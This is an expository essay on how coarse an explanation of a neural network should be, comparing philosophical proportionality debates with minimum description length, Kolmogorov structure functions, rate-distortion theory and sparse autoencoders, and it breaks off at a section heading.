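# Description length and compact proofs as criteria for choosing how coarse an explanation of a neural network should be

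## Why an accurate explanation of a network can still be too detailed

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large collection of numbers, which an automatic training process adjusts until the program does its task well. Nobody writes the rules that the finished network follows, so people who want to know how it reaches its answers have to study it afterwards. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that does this by looking inside the network. It produces explanations of what the parts do and how they combine to give the output, and these are usually much simpler than the network itself.

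Explanations of the same network can differ in grain, which is how finely they divide its states or parts. One researcher might list every number in the network while another offers a one-line algorithm, and both could be right. Two lines of research have tried to measure this difference. Minimum description length, an idea from statistics and information theory, measures the bits needed to write down an explanation together with whatever it gets wrong. The newer compact proofs approach measures the computation needed to turn an explanation into a guarantee about how well the network performs. Philosophers of science had already debated the problem for decades without such measures, under the name of proportionality, which says that an explanation should include the detail that makes a difference to the outcome and omit the rest. Their debate ran into an obstacle, which is the reason to ask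 whether a quantitative measure would help.

### From a list of weights to a one-line algorithm

A network's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they stay the same from one input to the next. When an input arrives, the network works through layers of small units, using the weights to multiply and add. Each unit ends up with a value that depends on the input, called its activation. A researcher can intervene on activations by stopping the computation partway, overwriting some of the values, and letting the rest of the network continue. The new values often come from running the same network on a different input.

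An invented network, far smaller than any in use, is enough to show what follows from this. It takes three digits, a, b and c, and outputs their sum. Between input and output sit three units with these activations:

- h₁ = 2a − b
- h₂ = 2b − a
- h₃ = c

The output is h₁ + h₂ + h₃. (Real networks apply a nonlinear step between layers, which this example leaves out to keep the arithmetic simple.) On the input 3, 4, 2, the activations are 2, 5 and 2, so the output is 9.

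We can explain how this network adds at several levels of detail. One explanation is a list of its twelve weights, nine leading into the middle layer and three leading out. Another is the set of equations just listed. A coarser explanation is a two-step algorithm: form the partial sum S = a + b, then add c. An even coarser one is that the network adds three digits. All four predict the right output on all 1,000 possible inputs, so they have perfect fidelity on inputs, where fidelity is how closely an explanation's predictions match what the network does.

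Fidelity on inputs is a weak test, though. An algorithm that first adds b to c and then adds a also gets all 1,000 sums right, using different intermediate steps. To distinguish such algorithms, researchers intervene on the network's activations and test for causal abstraction, a stronger criterion. A simpler causal model is a causal abstraction of a network when changing a variable in the model and making the corresponding change inside the network lead to the same output. An alignment map defines this correspondence by specifying which network states count as which values of a variable in the simpler model.

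For the partial-sum algorithm, the map S = h₁ + h₂ works. Suppose the network is processing 3, 4, 2, so S is 7. A researcher runs it separately on 1, 1, 5, where h₁ and h₂ are both 1 and S is 2, then copies those two activations into the original run. With S set to 2 and c still 2, the algorithm predicts an output of 4, and the network outputs 1 + 1 + 2 = 4. The map S = h₁ fails the same experiment. If h₁ alone carried the partial sum, copying only h₁ would also give 4, but h₂ is still 5, so the network outputs 1 + 5 + 2 = 8.

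Experiments can therefore refute a claim of causal abstraction, as long as the map between units and variables is reasonably simple. If each unit can be assigned to only one variable, no part of this network represents b + c. A map that can combine all three units does recover it, since (h₁ + 2h₂)/3 + h₃ equals b + c. But if any map were allowed, a successful match would mean very little.

The middle layer also contains distinctions that the output ignores. The 100 possible choices of digits a and b each give a different pair of activations h₁ and h₂, but these pairs have only 19 different sums. Eight of the pairs, for example, sum to 7. If a researcher sets the activations to 10 and −8, which no two digits would produce, the output is the same as for any other pair that sums to 2.

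So the partial-sum algorithm leaves out something that makes no difference to the answer, but fidelity is not a reason to prefer it to the equations for the three units. The equations predict every result that the algorithm predicts, under every intervention, as well as others, such as the value of h₁. If accuracy and coverage were the only criteria for a good explanation, the finest description would never be worse than a coarser one, and the best explanation of a network with billions of weights would be the list of its weights.

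### Sophie the pigeon

The philosopher Stephen Yablo's 1992 paper "Mental Causation" contains the standard example of an explanation with too much detail. Sophie, a pigeon trained to peck only at red things, sees a scarlet chip and pecks it. One could say she pecked because the chip was scarlet or because it was red. The chip was scarlet, but an explanation that mentions only scarlet leaves out the fact that any other shade of red would have had the same effect.

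Yablo's more exact definition compares a property with its more general and more specific relatives. Scarlet, for example, is a specific way of being red. A property is proportional to an effect if the effect would not have happened had a more general property been present without that property, and would still have happened had the property been present without some more specific version of itself. Red meets both conditions, because Sophie would not have pecked at a coloured chip that was not red, but would have pecked at a red chip that was not scarlet. Scarlet fails the first condition, because Sophie still pecks when the more general property, red, is present without scarlet.

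*Proportionality and Causal Dependence*, a commentary on the website Philosophy of Brains, gives the example of a 32-pound framed picture that falls from a hook that can hold up to 20 pounds. The proportional cause of the fall is that the picture weighs more than 20 pounds, and citing its exact weight is too fine-grained.

Readers of Yablo disagree about whether he considers the over-specific claim false. *Proportionality* (2021), on the same website, attributes to him the strong view that in Sophie's case the red claim is true and the scarlet claim is false. Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory autonomy*, reads the 1992 paper as setting no such condition on truth, and himself holds that the scarlet claim is true but explains less. Only this milder view is of much use for neural networks, because a correct list of weights is true, so any fault it has as an explanation must be something other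 than falsehood.

James Woodward's theory of causation, interventionism, suits neural networks unusually well. It treats causes and effects as variables, meaning anything that can take at least two values. X is a cause of Y if, in some background conditions, some intervention on X would change Y. Philosophers mostly have to imagine these interventions as idealised experiments that perhaps nobody could carry out, but someone studying a neural network can intervene on it with a few lines of code.

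On this theory, an explanation is valuable because it lets us answer questions about what would have happened had things been different. That standard alone does not favour coarse explanations, since more detail generally lets us answer more such questions. Woodward therefore added proportionality as a condition on the choice of variables. His 2010 version requires that the variable chosen as the cause convey accurate information about when each state of the effect occurs, and that it draw no distinctions that make no difference to the effect. Together, these conditions require a one-to-one match between the values of the cause and the values of the effect. A colour variable with the values "red" and "not red" matches "peck" and "no peck" in this way. So does the partial sum S when c is held fixed, because each value of S goes with one output and each output with one value of S. The pair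 of activations h₁ and h₂ does not, since many pairs go with the same output.

This looks like the missing criterion. It selects the level of detail at which the network's own behaviour changes, and it doesn't depend on taste.

### Franklin-Hall's objection

The condition is weaker than it appears. *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'* (Franklin-Hall, 2014) argues that it cannot favor coarse variables over fine ones at all, because interventionism allows too many variables.

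1. Any feature of the world that can take at least two values may serve as a variable. Interventionists deliberately impose no requirement that variables be natural or familiar.
2. "Scarlet caused the peck" is an unfinished claim until someone states what the alternative to scarlet is.
3. The usual choice, "not scarlet", makes the claim an easy target, because a maroon chip is not scarlet and Sophie pecks at it. But nothing obliges anyone to choose it. Let the alternative be cyan.
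4. An intervention that changed the chip from scarlet to cyan would have stopped the peck, so the scarlet–cyan variable is a cause by interventionist standards.
5. Scarlet goes with pecking and cyan with not pecking. The match is one-to-one, exactly as it is for red and not red.
6. The condition of 2010 therefore does not favour red over scarlet.

The trick works for any event with a cause that one could in principle intervene on. A researcher can pair the cause's actual state, described in any amount of detail, with another fully detailed state that would have led to a different outcome, and treat the two states as the values of one variable. In the adding network, such a variable has the values "h₁ = 2 and h₂ = 5" and "h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 1". With c at 2, the first gives an output of 9 and the second an output of 4. A researcher who copies activations between a single pair of inputs learns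 only this kind of contrast. An explanation built on one such comparison has the same structure as the scarlet–cyan explanation, however precise its numbers are.

Franklin-Hall considers the objection that the scarlet–cyan variable ignores nearly all the colours, and formulates a requirement of exhaustivity, under which the values of the cause should together cover all the circumstances that might bring the effect about or prevent it. This requirement favours "red" and "not red" over scarlet and cyan, but it favours long disjunctions even more. Suppose that Sophie would also have pecked if someone had fed her, tickled her chin or electrically stimulated her cerebellum. Then a variable with the values "red target or food or tickling or stimulation" and "none of these" covers more than the red variable does and still matches the pecking one-to-one, so it is more exhaustive. By the same reasoning,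 an ecologist should explain a shortage of rabbits by one enormous disjunction of foxes, floods, hunters, rabbit influenza and collapsed warrens instead of a boom in the fox population, but no science explains anything this way.

Woodward also values stability, the degree to which a causal relationship survives changes in background conditions, so Franklin-Hall tries adding it as one more repair. Stability doesn't rule out a lumped variable, even though each way of making Sophie peck has its own conditions. Red chips work only in the light, for example, and food may need air to carry its smell. These conditions can be written into the variable, so that it has one value for all the complete circumstances in which Sophie would peck and another for all the rest. The relationship is then perfectly stable, because no background conditions are left to change. This variable fully satisfies every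 requirement on the list but conveys almost nothing about why Sophie pecked.

In a network that adds numbers, we could define a variable that takes the value "nine" whenever the activations would produce an output of 9. This variable predicts the output perfectly but doesn't explain how the network adds, because the addition is now part of the variable's definition. A very permissive alignment map has the same problem, since the map itself can do the addition.

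Franklin-Hall restricts her argument to comparisons between a coarser and a finer description of the same features. She sets aside comparisons between an explanation that treats a mechanism as a black box and one that describes what is inside, because she thinks interventionism plainly favors the second, which can be used to answer more questions. Explanations of networks differ in both ways. Replacing h₁ and h₂ by their sum gives a coarser description, while "it adds three digits" treats the mechanism as a black box. Coarse explanations are therefore harder to defend in interpretability than in the pigeon case.

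She argues that interventionists need to restrict which variables an explanation can use, and that the two obvious restrictions are both unattractive. One is to require that variables correspond to natural properties. This is a metaphysical notion that Woodward has always wanted to avoid, and in practice people would probably decide which properties are natural by looking at what scientists already do. The other, proposed by the philosopher John Campbell, is to prefer variables that people can manipulate, but then the right level of detail for an explanation changes whenever someone invents a new instrument.

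### What the replies achieve

Woodward accepted that the scarlet–cyan case defeats his 2010 condition, and he replaced it in 2018. His second reason for replacing it was an example from Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober, in which a quantity Y depends on a quantity X, and X = 3 and X = 22 both give Y = 6. If we require one-to-one matching between values of X and Y, we have to find fault with "X = 3 caused Y = 6" because X = 22 gives the same result, which would be absurd.

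The new condition drops the matching requirement. We fix the effect to be explained and then, other things being equal, prefer the explanation that more fully represents how that effect depends on its causes, without implying any dependence that does not exist. Red is therefore preferable to the scarlet–cyan variable, because it covers what happens with maroon and green chips, which the scarlet–cyan variable omits.

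Woodward denies that the lumped variable represents the facts more fully. Colour, feeding and tickling can vary independently, so they are distinct variables, not rival values of one variable. If someone blindfolds Sophie, red chips stop working but tickling still works. A causal diagram with a separate arrow for each cause can show this by removing the arrow from colour, while a diagram with one lumped cause has no such arrow to remove. The lumped variable does worse because it leaves out dependencies that separate variables would include.

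Blanchard (2020), in *Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem*, reaches a similar result for single events, such as one particular peck, by comparing the information in each explanation. For an interventionist, explaining an event means identifying interventions that would have changed it. Any intervention that turns the chip cyan also makes it not red, so the red explanation already contains the information in the scarlet–cyan explanation. It also implies that every other non-red colour would have stopped the peck and that no other red would have. The lumped explanation, by contrast, lacks some of the information in the red one. It implies that Sophie would not have pecked if she had seen no red, eaten nothing and felt no tickle. This does not show that changing the colour alone would have been enough, because the peck might have been due to tickling.

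Blanchard draws two principles from the comparison. Covering more circumstances improves an explanation when the added ones are alternatives to those already included, as maroon is an alternative to scarlet. It weakens the explanation when it joins the actual cause to separate factors that one could have intervened on without changing the outcome. In his other example, Suzy throws a rock at a window at 3.8 metres per second, and any speed above 3 would have broken the glass. "Faster than 3 metres per second" is a better explanation than either the exact speed or "faster than 3 metres per second, or else a bomb went off nearby".

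These replies seem to me to have disposed of the lumping problem, or at any rate of the simple forms of it.

They also apply to the network. S and c are distinct because a researcher can set either one without changing the other. A variable that merged them into a single total would hide the fact that changing S alone changes the output.

The 2018 condition does not rule out variables that are too detailed. One example is a colour variable with a separate value for every shade, paired with a rule that assigns "peck" to each shade of red and "no peck" to every other shade. Franklin-Hall noted that the 2010 condition rules this variable out, because many shades go with the same response. The 2018 condition allows it, because anyone who knows the shade knows whether it is red, so the variable captures everything that depends on whether the colour is red. It omits nothing and implies nothing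 false. Woodward accepts that the explanation using shades ties with the one using red, and that it can be faulted at most for being "less efficient or economical". Blanchard concedes in a footnote that the revised condition no longer ranks red above the every-shade variable. He is not fully persuaded that Shapiro and Sober's case justifies giving up that ranking, but he does not argue the point.

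This is the form of the objection that matters for networks. A complete record of activations, with the weights as the rule that maps them to an output, is an every-shade variable. The revision that let proportionality handle the scarlet and cyan case also removed its only clause against listing every shade.

### Permission to be coarse

Woodward defends coarse explanations on the grounds of conditional irrelevance. Suppose that some coarse variables and some fine ones all make a difference to an effect. The fine variables are conditionally irrelevant if, once interventions have fixed the coarse variables, no further change in the fine ones that is consistent with those values alters the effect. Once the chip is fixed as red, its shade no longer matters. Once the temperature and other thermodynamic variables of a gas are fixed, almost every arrangement of its molecules gives the same large-scale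 behaviour. The adding network satisfies the condition exactly. With S fixed at 2, for example, the output is the same whether h₁ and h₂ are 1 and 1 or 10 and −8.

Whether such coarse variables exist depends on the system. The physicists Nigel Goldenfeld and Leo Kadanoff, whom Woodward quotes, point out that if microscopic detail always mattered, modelling a bulldozer would require modelling its quarks. Some of a network's behaviour could depend on fine detail in this way, and then no short explanation of that behaviour would be faithful.

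Woodward says that conditional irrelevance, where it holds, makes the coarse explanation no worse than the fine one, but not better. Proportionality therefore permits coarse variables without requiring them. He thinks it is misguided to demand that the coarse explanation be shown to be better, partly because philosophers often compare it with explanations nobody has. Nobody can derive the behaviour of the stock market from fundamental physics, for example, so nobody can reliably judge how good that explanation would be. Woodward applies his criteria only to explanations that someone can produce, and he compares this to the difference between claiming that a proof exists and giving the proof. In practice, this usually excludes the finest explanation, because nobody has it.

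Nobody can in practice derive economic outcomes from physics, so physics doesn't compete with economics as an explanation. This barrier is absent for neural networks, because the weights are stored in a file and running the network derives the output exactly from the weights and the input. Woodward allows that a derivation can count as exhibited even if no human could follow it.

He could answer that running a network settles one what-if question at a time, whereas an explanation should let people read off the pattern of dependence. That seems right, and it fairly describes what is wrong with a list of weights. But enough computation would extract the pattern from the list. For the adding network, 1,000 runs would cover the inputs, but a large language model has far too many possible inputs to run. The list and the algorithm therefore differ in how much work it takes to get the pattern from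 them.

An explanation's complexity also matters because conditional irrelevance is rarely perfect. Suppose the output of the adding network also shifted by a hundredth of h₁. The partial-sum algorithm would then be slightly wrong, and only an explanation that tracked h₁ separately would be exact. Woodward's condition, taken strictly, favours the exact explanation, but most people would keep the algorithm and accept the error. Woodward grants in a footnote that scientists sometimes leave out small or rare influences because including them is not worth the complication, and that complexity then matters in addition to the number of questions an explanation answers. He does not say how to weigh one against the other, so his allowance for coarser explanations does not help us decide how much error to accept. This hardly matters when the error is a hundredth of h₁, but it would if the error were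 a fifth.

Franklin-Hall's positive proposal, in *The Causal Economy Approach to Scientific Explanation*, also weighs an explanation's complexity against what it delivers. The best explanations cite causes that are abstract, which keeps the explanation simple, and that make the event robust. The idea is appealing in the case of the every-shade variable, since red gives the same predictions about pecking with far fewer distinctions. To apply it to a network, someone has to choose a unit of complexity and decide how much accuracy justifies adding one unit. Bits and steps of computation can both be counted. It is still an open question whether either count can supply the preference for coarser explanations that the interventionist condition lacks, and whether that preference would come from something in the network or only from how someone chose to write the explanation down.

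## How minimum description length chooses a grain

Minimum description length (MDL) compares explanations by how many binary digits it takes to send someone a record of what happened. The sender transmits the explanation first, then the corrections needed to recover the record from it. A more detailed explanation takes more digits to send but needs fewer corrections. Under MDL, the best explanation is the one that makes the whole message shortest.

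### Why an outcome of probability p costs −log₂ p bits

A binary digit, or bit, distinguishes two possibilities, so four bits are enough to report which of 16 shades a coloured chip has. If some shades are more common than others, the sender can save bits by giving them shorter codewords. But the supply of short codewords is limited, because no codeword may be the beginning of another if the receiver is to tell where each one ends. If 0 is a codeword, for example, every other codeword has to begin with 1, so 0 uses up half of the available strings. In general, a codeword of length ℓ uses up a share of 2^−ℓ, and the shares in a code cannot add up to more than 1. This limit is the Kraft inequality.

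Probabilities are also shares that add up to 1. The code with the shortest average length gives each outcome a share equal to its probability p, so the outcome's codeword is −log₂ p bits long. An outcome with probability 1/2 takes 1 bit, one with probability 1/16 takes 4 bits, one with probability 15/16 takes only about 0.093 bits, and one that is certain takes 0 bits. Nobody can send a fraction of a binary digit, but a sender who encodes a long run of outcomes together can get very close to the fractional average.

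Conversely, choosing the length of each codeword implicitly assigns a probability to each outcome.

### Paying for the explanation and for its mistakes

Rissanen (1978), in *Modeling by Shortest Data Description*, used this to choose statistical models. The number of digits needed to write down a series of observations depends on the model one assumes to have produced it. Finding the model with the shortest description therefore settles both how many parameters the model should have and what their values should be. The code has two parts, with a total length of

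L(M) + L(D | M).

Here L(M) is the number of bits needed to state the model M, and L(D | M) is the number needed to state the data D to someone who already has the model. If the model gives the data probability p, L(D | M) is −log₂ p bits. *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (Grünwald and Roos, 2019) describes several newer codes that merge the two parts, but the two-part code is still in use, and it suits explanations because it keeps the explanation separate from its errors.

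The L(M) term prevents a copy of the data from being the best model. Such a copy predicts all the data with certainty, but describing it takes as many bits as describing the data directly, so it provides no compression.

Gao, Li and Vitanyi (2000) tested minimum description length as a way of choosing grain in *Applying MDL to learn best model granularity*. In one experiment, a program learned a person's handwriting from 186 drawings, three for each of 62 letters and digits. It stored each character as a chain of points taken at a regular interval along the pen stroke. A short interval preserves the wobbles of the hand, and a long one loses the character's shape. The length of the model depended on the number of stored points, and the length of the errors depended on the number of points in the drawings that the program misread. The total was lowest at an interval of 8. When the same person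 drew the 62 characters again, the program read all of them correctly at intervals of 5, 6 and 7, and did worse at shorter intervals.

The other experiment used a small neural network to model a robot arm. The total length was lowest with 7 units in the middle layer, while 8 units gave the best predictions on positions outside the training data. The paper's abstract describes the predicted and best values as coinciding, but the predictions in both experiments were off by one. The codes were also crude, and each wrong answer about the arm added 32 bits however wrong it was. Even so, the grain with the lowest total length, computed only from the training data, was close to the one that worked best on new data.

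### Kolmogorov's division between regularity and noise

In those experiments the researchers designed the codes. A more general approach lets any computer program serve as a description. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and stops. Changing the programming language can change K(x), but by at most a constant that is the same for every x. A string of a million zeros has a very short program, while a record of a million coin flips almost certainly has none much shorter than itself.

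On its own, K(x) is no guide to grain, because it counts the pattern in x together with the accidents. In 1974 the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov proposed a way to separate them, which Vereshchagin and Vitányi, in *Kolmogorov's Structure Functions and Model Selection*, worked out in detail. A model of x is now any finite set S of strings that has x as a member. Someone who has the list of strings in S can pick out x by its position, which takes log₂|S| bits, where |S| is the number of strings in the set. The structure function gives the fewest bits that remain to be sent when the model's own complexity may not exceed α:

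h_x(α) = min { log₂|S| : x ∈ S and K(S) ≤ α }.

Stating S and then the position of x in S gives a two-part code for x, so its total length is at least K(x), up to a constant. A model that brings the total down to K(x) is a sufficient statistic for x, and the simplest such model is the minimal sufficient statistic. *Algorithmic information theory* (2008) describes this statistic as dividing the information in x into relevant structure and the remaining randomness.

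Suppose, for example, that x consists of 1,000 coin flips followed by 1,000 zeros. Three possible models have roughly these costs:

| Model | Bits to state the model | Bits to pick out x | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All strings of 2,000 digits | a few | 2,000 | about 2,000 |
| All strings of 2,000 digits that end in 1,000 zeros | a few more | 1,000 | about 1,000 |
| x alone | about 1,000 | 0 | about 1,000 |

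The set of all strings underfits because it leaves out the zeros. The set of strings ending in zeros captures the only regularity in x and is the minimal sufficient statistic. The set containing only x overfits because it includes the coin flips in the model.

The last two totals are practically the same, and Vereshchagin and Vitányi show that this holds in general. Once the model's complexity reaches that of the minimal sufficient statistic, each further bit in the best model removes one bit of noise, so the total stays at K(x). Total length therefore does not favour the coarser of these models over the finer ones. That preference comes from a separate rule to take the simplest model among those that tie. Woodward's revised condition left the same kind of tie between the explanation that lists every shade and the one that cites red, but Kolmogorov's scheme includes an explicit rule for breaking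 it.

The scheme is an ideal that nobody can apply directly, because no computer program can find the minimal sufficient statistic of an arbitrary string, as *On the equivalence between minimal sufficient statistics, minimal typical models* (2009) notes. Many of Vereshchagin and Vitányi's results also hold only up to a term that grows with the logarithm of the string's length, so they cannot separate two explanations that differ by four bits. Vereshchagin and Shen prove in *Algorithmic statistics* (2016) that some strings have no good simple model. Sampling from a simple distribution hardly ever produces such a string, and they regard it as a philosophical question whether any occur in the real world.

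Kolmogorov complexity also ignores how long a program takes to run, which matters for grain. In Conway's Game of Life, a few simple rules update a grid of cells step by step, and shapes emerge that move and collide in predictable ways. Given the starting grid, the shortest description of what happens is just the fine-grained rules for single cells, and an observer with unlimited computing power needs nothing else. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, point out that an observer with limited computing power would instead learn the kinds of shape and how they behave. Coarse variables are therefore worth having in this example only when computation is limited. The paper defines epiplexity as the information in the model that minimises description length under a limit on computation, so the same data can be random for one observer and structured for another.

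### Sixteen shades

Practical versions of MDL replace the shortest program with a code that people can write down and compute. The example of Sophie the pigeon, with invented numbers, shows how such a code favours one grain over another. There are 16 shades of chip, and a sender wants to state exactly which ones Sophie pecks at.

The fine-grained explanation is a table with one bit for each of the 16 shades, 1 for a peck and 0 for no peck, so it is 16 bits long. The coarse explanation specifies which shades are red, then gives one rule for red and one for everything else. Specifying which shades are red also takes one bit per shade, and each rule takes one more bit. The coarse explanation is therefore 18 bits long, two bits longer than the table.

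"Sophie pecks at red" sounds short because English speakers already share the word "red". A receiver who lacks the word needs its definition, which contains everything that was in the table.

The coarse explanation is shorter when the definition has more than one use. Suppose red chips also make Sophie coo, and she has m behaviours in all that depend on the same division between red and other shades. A separate table for each behaviour takes 16m bits. The coarse explanation includes the division only once, in 16 bits, and adds two bits per behaviour, for a total of 16 + 2m. With two behaviours, the tables take 32 bits and the coarse explanation takes 20. With ten, the tables take 160 bits and the coarse explanation takes 36.

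It can also win with a single behaviour if the red shades are easy to specify. Number the shades from 1 to 16 in the order of a colour chart, and let the red ones be 5 to 9. Four bits give the first red shade and four more give the last, so with the two rules the explanation costs 10 bits against the table's 16. The discount applies to very few categories. There are 65,536 ways to select some of the shades, and only 136 of them are unbroken runs. A scattered category such as shades 2, 5, 11 and 14 gets no benefit, and by the Kraft inequality any code that makes runs cheap has to make something else more expensive. (Which patterns deserve to be cheap depends on the language in which people choose to write explanations.)

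Merging the shades into one category therefore saves bits only if the category follows a regularity that shortens the code or the explanation uses the category repeatedly. The category wins, for example, when the red shades form a run or matter for several behaviours. If they are scattered and matter for only one behaviour, the table is shorter. The philosophers' criterion doesn't distinguish these cases, because the exact shade of a red chip is conditionally irrelevant, in Woodward's sense, in all of them.

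### One shade that breaks the rule

Suppose that Sophie never pecks at shade 7, although it lies in the middle of the reds. The sender can add this exception to the explanation, which takes 4 bits because it means naming one of 16 shades. Or the sender can say only that Sophie pecks at red and correct the errors as they come up.

What the errors cost depends on how many trials she has to report. In each trial someone shows Sophie a shade picked at random, the receiver knows which one, and the sender reports whether Sophie pecked. The simple rule is wrong on average once in 16 trials. A suitable code treats an error as an event with probability 1/16, so an error costs 4 bits and a correct prediction costs 0.093. The average cost of a trial is

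(1/16) × 4 + (15/16) × 0.093 ≈ 0.337 bits.

Naming the exception takes 4 bits, after which the explanation is never wrong and the trials take no further bits. Leaving it out takes an average of 0.337 bits per trial, so naming it gives a shorter description on average from about 12 trials onward. In just under half of all runs of 12 trials, however, shade 7 never comes up, and a sender who knew only the record would have no reason to mention it.

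Naming a rarer exception still shortens the total description, but only after more trials. If shade 7 came up only once in 1,000 trials, leaving it out would add about 0.0114 bits per trial, and naming it would give a shorter total after about 350 trials.

Statistical models behave in the same way. Grünwald and Roos give the general formula for well-behaved models with k adjustable parameters. The code length for n observations is the length under the best-fitting parameter values, plus (k/2) log₂ n, plus a constant. Each parameter adds about half of log₂ n bits because n observations determine it only to within roughly 1/√n, so the sender has to specify one of about √n distinguishable values. This added length grows very slowly with n, whereas the saving from a parameter that improves the predictions grows in proportion to n. For example, a parameter that saves a hundredth of a bit per observation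 adds 3.3 bits and saves 1 with 100 observations, so it should be left out. With 1,000 observations it adds 5 bits and saves 10, and with a million it adds 10 and saves 10,000, so in both cases it should be kept.

A long enough record therefore justifies including any real effect in the explanation, even a shift of a hundredth of h₁ in the adding network's output.

Gao and colleagues call it "exactly right" that a small training set favours simple models, because the amount of data has to justify a model's complexity. That is right for people learning from limited data, because they are uncertain, but there is no uncertainty in Sophie's case, because the sender already knows about shade 7. The preferred explanation changes between the eleventh trial and the twelfth, even though nothing changes in Sophie or in what makes a difference to her pecking. The problem is worse for a neural network,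 because the researcher decides how often to run it and could as easily collect ten million outputs as ten.

We can see where the dependence comes from by writing the total length as

L(M) + n × e(M),

where e(M) is the average number of bits per trial that the model's errors cost. The number n now acts as an exchange rate between length and accuracy, since it says how many bits of explanation are worth spending to save one bit per trial. Woodward's account had no such rate. MDL has one, but it comes from the size of the record.

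One could set n by counting every possible input once. For Sophie, n is then 16 trials, so naming the exception is better than leaving it out, which adds 5.4 bits on average. For the network that adds three digits, n is 1,000. This works for small, closed tasks, but a large language model has so many possible inputs that almost any detail would save more bits than it takes to state. Strings that nobody will ever type would also count as much as ordinary sentences.

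### Choosing the tolerance first

A different reply gives up the sum. We decide in advance how much error to allow and then take the shortest explanation that stays within the limit. Engineers do this whenever they compress sound or pictures and accept some loss, and the theory behind it is rate–distortion theory, where distortion means the error that the compressed version leaves. Vereshchagin and Vitányi, in *Rate Distortion and Denoising of Individual Data Using Kolmogorov complexity*, apply it to single strings. For a string x and a permitted distortion δ they define

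r_x(δ) = min { C(y) : d(x, y) ≤ δ },

where C(y) is the Kolmogorov complexity of a substitute description y, in a slightly simpler variant than K, and d(x, y) measures how far y departs from x.

With the practical code from before, and leaving aside the few bits needed to say which type of explanation follows, Sophie's case looks like this:

| Explanation | Bits | Share of trials it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
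| Sophie never pecks | 1 | 25% |
| She pecks at shades 5 to 9 | 10 | 6.25% |
| She pecks at shades 5 to 9, except 7 | 14 | 0% |
| The full table | 16 | 0% |

Limiting the share of errors, rather than their total description length, solves the sample-size problem because the number of trials no longer affects the choice of explanation. With a tolerance of 10 per cent, the best explanation is that she pecks at shades 5 to 9, whether after a dozen trials or a million.

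But the tolerance now determines the grain, as the sample size did before. At 5 per cent the explanation has to name shade 7, and at 30 per cent it becomes "Sophie never pecks", which is a poor explanation of a pigeon trained to peck. Nothing about Sophie determines which tolerance is right. *Causality in the human niche* (2025), a paper on what machine learning could take from human causal reasoning, similarly suggests accepting some inconsistency between a coarse causal model and a fine one if that makes the coarse one "sufficiently simple". It adds that the advantages and disadvantages of models at several scales have yet to be characterised precisely.

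Someone also has to choose the measure of distortion. The table counts every wrong trial equally, but a trainer who cared only about false predictions of a peck, or only about shade 7, would rank the explanations differently. Vereshchagin and Vitányi say that choosing a distortion measure usually means selecting which aspects of the data are relevant. Engineers compressing a sound file, for instance, can reasonably choose a measure that penalises the loss of inaudible frequencies only lightly, because they already know what listeners can hear. Here, somebody has to decide much of what is relevant before the calculation starts, although proportionality was supposed to determine which details of a cause are relevant to its effect.

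The data can sometimes suggest a tolerance. Vereshchagin and Vitányi report an experiment on a simple image of a cross with artificial noise added. Kolmogorov complexity is not computable, so the experimenters approximated it with an ordinary compression program. As the description of the noisy cross grew longer, its distortion fell quickly up to about 250 bits and then much more slowly, until about 3,100 bits reproduced the noisy image exactly. The description at about 250 bits differed from the original cross in only three places, and most of the additional bits encoded noise. In *Approximating Rate-Distortion Graphs of Individual Data*, de Rooij and Vitányi applied the same approach to several kinds of data with good results, though their searches were slow.

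A researcher could look for such a bend and set the tolerance there. However, Vereshchagin and Vitányi prove that, under mild conditions on the distortion measure, the curve for a single string can have almost any downward-sloping shape, so it may have several bends or none. The cross had a clear bend because its noise was random and unrelated to the shape. Sophie refuses shade 7 every time, and a network that always gives the same output for the same input has no random noise either, so whatever a coarse explanation gets wrong is something the network reliably does. In Sophie's table, the first 9 extra bits reduce errors by about 2.1 percentage points per bit and the next 4 by about 1.6, so the curve hardly bends at red and gives no reason to stop there.

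## Sparse autoencoders chosen by description length

In the rate–distortion approach, the researcher chooses a tolerance for error and a code in which to write the explanation. For the activations of large networks, a common code is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained to rewrite a list of activations as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. Researchers choose how many entries the dictionary has and roughly how many are in use at a time, and these two numbers determine how coarse the explanation is. A smaller dictionary might have one entry for all dogs, while a larger one might have an entry for each breed.

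### From activations to features and back

A language model processes text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, every token has its own list of activations, which is 768 numbers long in GPT-2 Small. The individual numbers are hard to interpret because each one often responds to several unrelated things. Many researchers therefore assume that the list is a sum of directions, each of which is itself a list of 768 numbers and stands for one concept. For example, the activations for the token "Canada" might be the sum of directions for "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun" (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025, *Sparse but Wrong*). A network can use far more than 768 such directions, as long as only a few are present at any one token.

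An SAE is meant to recover these directions without anyone listing them in advance. It processes each token in three steps.

1. The encoder multiplies the activations x by a matrix of weights and adds an offset, which gives one score for each of the D features in the dictionary.
2. A sparsity rule sets most of the scores to zero. The remaining scores form the code z, which records the active features and their strengths.
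3. The decoder multiplies the direction of each active feature by its strength and adds up the results, plus another offset, to give the reconstruction x̂. The dictionary is the full set of these directions.

Training adjusts the encoder and the dictionary together to reduce

‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(z).

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is a sparsity penalty that grows with the activity in z. A larger λ gives fewer active features and more error. The average number of active features per token is called L0, and some SAEs set it directly. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that TopK SAEs keep a fixed number of the highest scores for each example, while BatchTopK SAEs fix only the average over a batch, so a complicated example can have more active features than a simple one.

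After training, someone labels each feature by looking at the texts that activate it. In this section, "feature" means an entry in the dictionary, whether or not the network uses anything that corresponds to it.

People often set the two numbers by rules of thumb. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) picks the λ that brings the average number of active features closest to 50, or to about 80 in one part of the robot's network. *Med-SegLens* (2026), which studies networks that outline structures in medical images, compares dictionaries with expansion factors of 8, 16 and 32 and chooses 16. The smallest dictionary had broad, mixed features, while the largest had fragmented features and many that were never active. These choices are sensible, but they don't rest on a general reason for using 50 or 16.

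Error and sparsity alone are not enough to choose a dictionary size, because a large enough dictionary can improve both. At the extreme, the dictionary has one feature for every activation vector in the data. L0 is then 1 and the error is zero, but the dictionary is just a copy of the data, like Kolmogorov's model that contains only x.

### The SAE as a message

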